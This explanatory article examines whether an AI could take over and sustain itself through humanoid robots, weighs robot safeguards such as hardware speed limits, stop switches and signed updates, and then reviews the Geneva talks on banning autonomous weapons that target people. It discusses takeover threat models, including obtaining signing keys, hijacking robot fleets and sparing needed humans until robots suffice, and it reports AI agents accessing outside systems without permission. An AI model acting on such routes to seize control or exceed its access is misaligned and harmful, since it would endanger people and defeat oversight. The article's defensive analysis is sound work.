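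There are few public figures on how long humanoids last. AgiBot has made 20,000 robots, but it told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that long-term maintenance was an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype. For industrial robots, a more mature product, IFR reported more than 600,000 installations in 2025 and a 9 per cent rise in the number operating. This implies that roughly 190,000 went out of service, and people do most of the work of replacing them.

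Batteries limit humanoids too, though less than they limit racing drones. A robot that worked for two hours and charged for one could work 112 hours a week, nearly three times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. If such robots also worked as fast as people, the AI would need far fewer than 30 million of them.

The robots would use little electricity. At an assumed average of 500 watts each, 30 million would need 15 gigawatts, less than half a per cent of the world's supply. The AI system would have more difficulty keeping that supply running, because power stations need fuel and storms bring down lines. Without electricity, many people would die but others would survive, whereas an AI system stops when its computers lose power.

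Chips may be the hardest part. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a capable enough AI could learn by trial and error.

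An AI would also have some time to learn. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years (0.95¹⁰). A shortage of new chips would therefore not protect people soon after a takeover. It would matter more before a takeover, because it would give an AI that planned ahead a reason not to remove the people it still needed.

Cotra and Lee mostly agree that the things to watch over the next few years are the number of humanoids, their cost, their hands and how easily people can repair them. Cotra would also like someone to map how many people each stage of AI production needs. She added that an AI far more intelligent than people might avoid the need for humanoids by inventing tiny self-copying machines, possibly based on biology. No one has built such machines, so production figures for humanoids offer little guidance on that possibility.

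### Can AI models control the robots?

Robots that can outrun people still struggle with unfamiliar objects. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study the safety of AI in robots, cite tests in which AI models trained on large collections of robot data failed at object-handling tasks they had not been trained on. They also describe a partial exception, π0.5, which Physical Intelligence used to tidy unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Indirect examples, such as recordings of other robots, pictures from the web and written labels, made up 97.6 per cent of its training examples. This supports Cotra's view that the AI models that control robots can improve without years of practice in every new place.

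It gives less support to the idea that one update could turn every robot against people. Alt and colleagues note that an AI model still needs adapting to each robot's body and task. A program that makes one company's humanoid climb stairs might make another's fall over, and a robot vacuum cleaner without hands can't pick things up, whatever program it runs.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found security flaws in commercial robots. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission.

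Neither fact gives an AI control of a robot force. A flaw usually affects particular products, and access to a company's data does not by itself let an AI control any motors. To command a force, the AI would have to take over many robots, direct them in useful physical work, stop their owners and makers from regaining control, and have someone charge and repair them. The incidents do make it easier to believe that a more capable AI could find a way into poorly protected robots.

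### Safeguards in the robots

Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots with only the abilities their jobs require. A robot that only vacuums does not need arms, and a robot without a powerful computer is less useful to an attacker who wants to run AGI on it. They also propose keeping AGI out of the software that directly controls robots and banning armed, general-purpose AGI robots from civilian use.

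Speed limits are a simple example, because the energy of a moving robot is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 35-kilogram robot carries about 18 joules at 1 metre per second and 280 at 4. But a limit in the software disappears if an attacker replaces the software, so a safer design would use motors and gears that cannot exceed it. Some jobs make this impossible. A care robot that lifts a 70-kilogram patient must exert nearly 700 newtons, which is also enough to hold someone down.

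A local stop control would let anyone nearby cut power to the motors without going through the robot's software. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a whole fleet might mean visiting many homes, hospitals and warehouses. A switch on each robot would partly solve this, because millions of owners could use theirs at the same time. It would not help someone who was asleep or could not reach it, and a walking robot that lost power might fall on someone nearby.

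Software signatures can stop an outsider from installing a malicious update. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot refuses any update without a valid signature. This does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer, a government that controls the manufacturer or an AI system that has obtained the key. Vermeer and colleagues would also allow updates only while a robot was at rest and physically connected to an authorised charging station. If most robots charged every day, a malicious update with a valid signature could still reach them within a day. Sending each update to a few robots first would give people more time to notice a problem.

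RAND's proposals would block wireless signals from unauthorised sources but require an encrypted channel through which people could remotely redirect a robot or shut it down safely. But Alt and colleagues warn that permanent connections are a security risk. A channel that could only stop robots would be less dangerous if misused than one that could steer them, although switching off every hospital robot at once could also hurt people.

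Buying from several suppliers limits how many robots a single fault can affect. AgiBot and Unitree together supplied about three quarters of humanoids in the first half of 2026 and 55 per cent in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a serious compromise, a country with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of all its robots. With ten equal, independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 40 per cent, but each compromise affects only a tenth of the robots, and the chance of losing them all is almost nil. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers use the same AI model or software component.

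Vermeer and colleagues were especially concerned about dependence on China. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* reported in August 2026 that the United States had banned imports of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs over data security fears. Such a ban removes one source of risk but could leave buyers with fewer suppliers.

All of these measures have drawbacks, because the same abilities make a robot both dangerous and useful. Vermeer and colleagues found few restrictions, if any, that would improve security without harming the economy. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. According to Alt and colleagues, existing standards focus mostly on preventing hard collisions and barely cover other hazards, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler.

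Enforcement is another difficulty. A reader of Understanding AI proposed that repair robots should obey only an operator on site, who might control up to ten of them. Another reader replied that an inspector could not easily tell whether a robot had a hidden wireless connection, and that the robot's dexterity would be easier to check. But a limit on dexterity would rule out many of the repairs people want robots to make.

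Vermeer and colleagues argue for settling these rules while robots are still few and designs are cheap to change. A later law could require new software for robots already in people's homes, but requiring weaker motors would mean rebuilding or replacing the robots.

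## The proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that helps victims of war and promotes the laws that protect them, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people. *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) also proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain, and restricting all other autonomous weapons.

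A later position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has switched it on, strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing it should hit. The sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or something else in the surroundings. The weapon does not have to contain any AI. An anti-personnel landmine meets the definition, and its target profile may be just a certain weight on a plate.

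Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The laws of war still require commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that they must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. They can often do this for a warship, which remains a military target until it sinks or surrenders, but a person's status can change within seconds, when a soldier drops his rifle or a civilian picks one up. The ICRC also argues that it is unethical for people to leave decisions about life and death to machines.

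### A warm, upright, moving shape

Suppose a machine guards a field and fires at anything at least 3°C warmer than the ground, at least 1.5 times as tall as it is wide, and moving at 0.2 metres per second or faster. The readings in the table are invented.

| Person | Warmer than ground by | Height ÷ width | Speed | Machine fires? | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier advancing with a rifle | 5°C | 3 | 1.2 m/s | Yes | Yes |
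| Farmer walking across the field | 5°C | 3 | 1.2 m/s | Yes | No |
| Soldier coming forward with his hands up | 5°C | 4 | 0.8 m/s | Yes | No |
| Soldier crawling forward to attack | 5°C | 0.3 | 0.3 m/s | No | Yes |

The farmer and the advancing soldier give identical readings, so no change to the three thresholds could separate them. When the surrendering soldier raises his hands, his shape becomes taller and narrower, so it matches the profile slightly better.

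A camera that recognised rifles would help, but people who are not lawful targets may carry them too. Some farmers in a war zone carry guns. Army medics may carry them for self-defence without losing their legal protection, and a man who is surrendering may still have one on his back. A soldier deciding whether to shoot could consider what the person had just done, what he seemed to be trying to do and who lived nearby, whereas the machine can only apply a target profile that its designers wrote in advance.

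An empty field may also not stay empty. If civilians cross it at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one of them crosses within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

This is about 10 per cent for one hour and 91 per cent for a day. The ICRC therefore wants to limit how long the weapons that would remain legal can operate, and over how large an area. It would also allow them only in places without civilians and require supervision by someone who can switch them off.

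According to the ICRC's position paper, armies already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way. Examples are guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and devices that protect a tank from incoming projectiles. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor. Landmines are the main exception.

### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

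GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It did not prohibit weapons that target people, so an army could have used such a weapon wherever it was confident of meeting only enemy soldiers who were still fighting.

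The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any weapon whose target profile represents people and any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same words to define those mines. A weapon that attacked tanks would still be legal even though it killed the crew, because its target profile would represent a vehicle.

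The group adopted its final report on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes a weakened text that still requires human control and judgement. The summary does not mention a ban on targeting people. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relayed a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the word "predictable" and a requirement for people to review military targets that AI had identified. An expert had predicted to Defense One (2021) that states would argue over what counted as an "unpredictable" weapon.

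They also narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. An agreement on those terms would not restrain a ruler who sent autonomous weapons against protesters in peacetime.

The definition leaves another gap. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous if it can select its own targets, whatever its designers intended. But the definition apparently excludes attacks on a specific group people chose beforehand, such as a particular formation. It would therefore cover a machine that looks for any soldier, but perhaps not one sent after a particular platoon, even if that machine found and shot each soldier in it by itself.

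### Votes and positions

Supporters of new rules have done better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Only Russia, North Korea and Belarus opposed an earlier resolution in December 2024, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for negotiations while hoping they produce only guidelines.

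The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

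WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), which named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. In October the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. RBC-Ukraine reported that diplomats had told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately stalled while the Americans looked for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, although France had joined a statement in October that called human control over the use of force urgent.

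China's position is less clear. It abstained in October, yet RBC-Ukraine listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China was being deliberately ambiguous by supporting a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". That promise commits China to little while Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty.

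Supporters could negotiate a ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* cites the precedent of anti-personnel mines, which the convention only restricts but a separate treaty bans. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states recently left it because they feared a Russian attack. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might bind mainly the countries least likely to build them, at least at first.

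### US policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. It permits autonomous weapons that select people as targets, though senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before use. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and IANS reported that it had not appeared by late September.

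The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon envisions in a new chapter that AI will start actions while people monitor it. It adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An official replied that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true, since the chapter is about the future.

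In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Despite its name, the command's mission covers unmanned systems in general, many of which have remote operators, so it is weak evidence that the United States plans to let machines choose whom to kill.

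### Objections to a ban

A ban would be hard to verify. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can have the same camera, rotors and explosive, and differ only in software that their owner can replace overnight. A government that cheated could also forge any records inspectors demanded of who approved each strike. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as a success, even though it has no inspectors. But a blinding laser leaves a distinctive injury, whereas a bullet wound looks the same whether a person or a program aimed the gun. The better argument for a ban is that it would make it harder to buy, export and train with such weapons openly, as an army that wanted thousands of them would need to do.

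Governments also argue that they need autonomous weapons for defence because people may react too slowly. This argument is convincing for missiles, which the ICRC's proposal would still allow machines to shoot down. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds. A person running at 5 metres per second takes 20 minutes to cover the same distance, which leaves plenty of time for an operator to check a screen.

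Jamming is a more serious problem, because a remotely operated gun is useless if its operator can't communicate with it. A fixed gun on a border can have a buried cable, and some drones already trail an optical fibre, but neither would help a small army whose robots must move freely under heavy jamming. A ban would leave such an army somewhat worse off, especially if its enemy ignored it.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Machines do not panic or take revenge, and they can hold their fire because they have no life to protect. The Russian operators who bombed civilians in Kherson show how badly people can violate those laws. If a machine proved much better at sparing civilians in realistic tests, including tests with people trying to surrender, the practical case for a ban would weaken, but the ethical case would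 remain because it depends on who makes the decision, regardless of how often the decision is right.

Under a ban, an army could still use better recognition software to block an operator's shot when the camera showed a child or someone with raised hands. This would protect civilians from some human errors, while the operator, not the software, would select targets and decide whether to fire.

Some delegates in Geneva thought the existing laws of war were enough. Those laws forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but each government decides whether its own weapon complies. A rule against any target profile that represents a person would leave less room for argument, though it would also prohibit some uses that might otherwise be lawful.

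### What the ban would leave out

The ICRC's proposed ban would not have covered the Kherson attacks, because a human operator chose each target. The proposal also allows a drone to steer itself towards someone an operator has selected. It does not restrict sensing, so police could still use radar to find people behind a wall.

The definition also excludes software that recommends targets for a person to approve. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces picked out almost 1,000 targets with the help of a chatbot made by Anthropic, according to IANS. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. The number of reviewers is not public, but approval under such time pressure may amount to little more than pressing a button.

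The ban would not affect most police robots and drones, because people operate them. The ICRC warns in its working paper that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread from armies to police forces, which are normally allowed to use force only when absolutely necessary. Its proposed wording prohibits developing such weapons as well as using them, which could keep some from reaching police.

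An AI system that had taken control of robots would have no reason to obey a treaty, and neither would a ruler who had already decided to break his own country's laws. A ban could at most leave them with fewer machines ready to hunt people. They could still arm ordinary robots, or take over remotely operated weapons and replace the software that waits for a human command.
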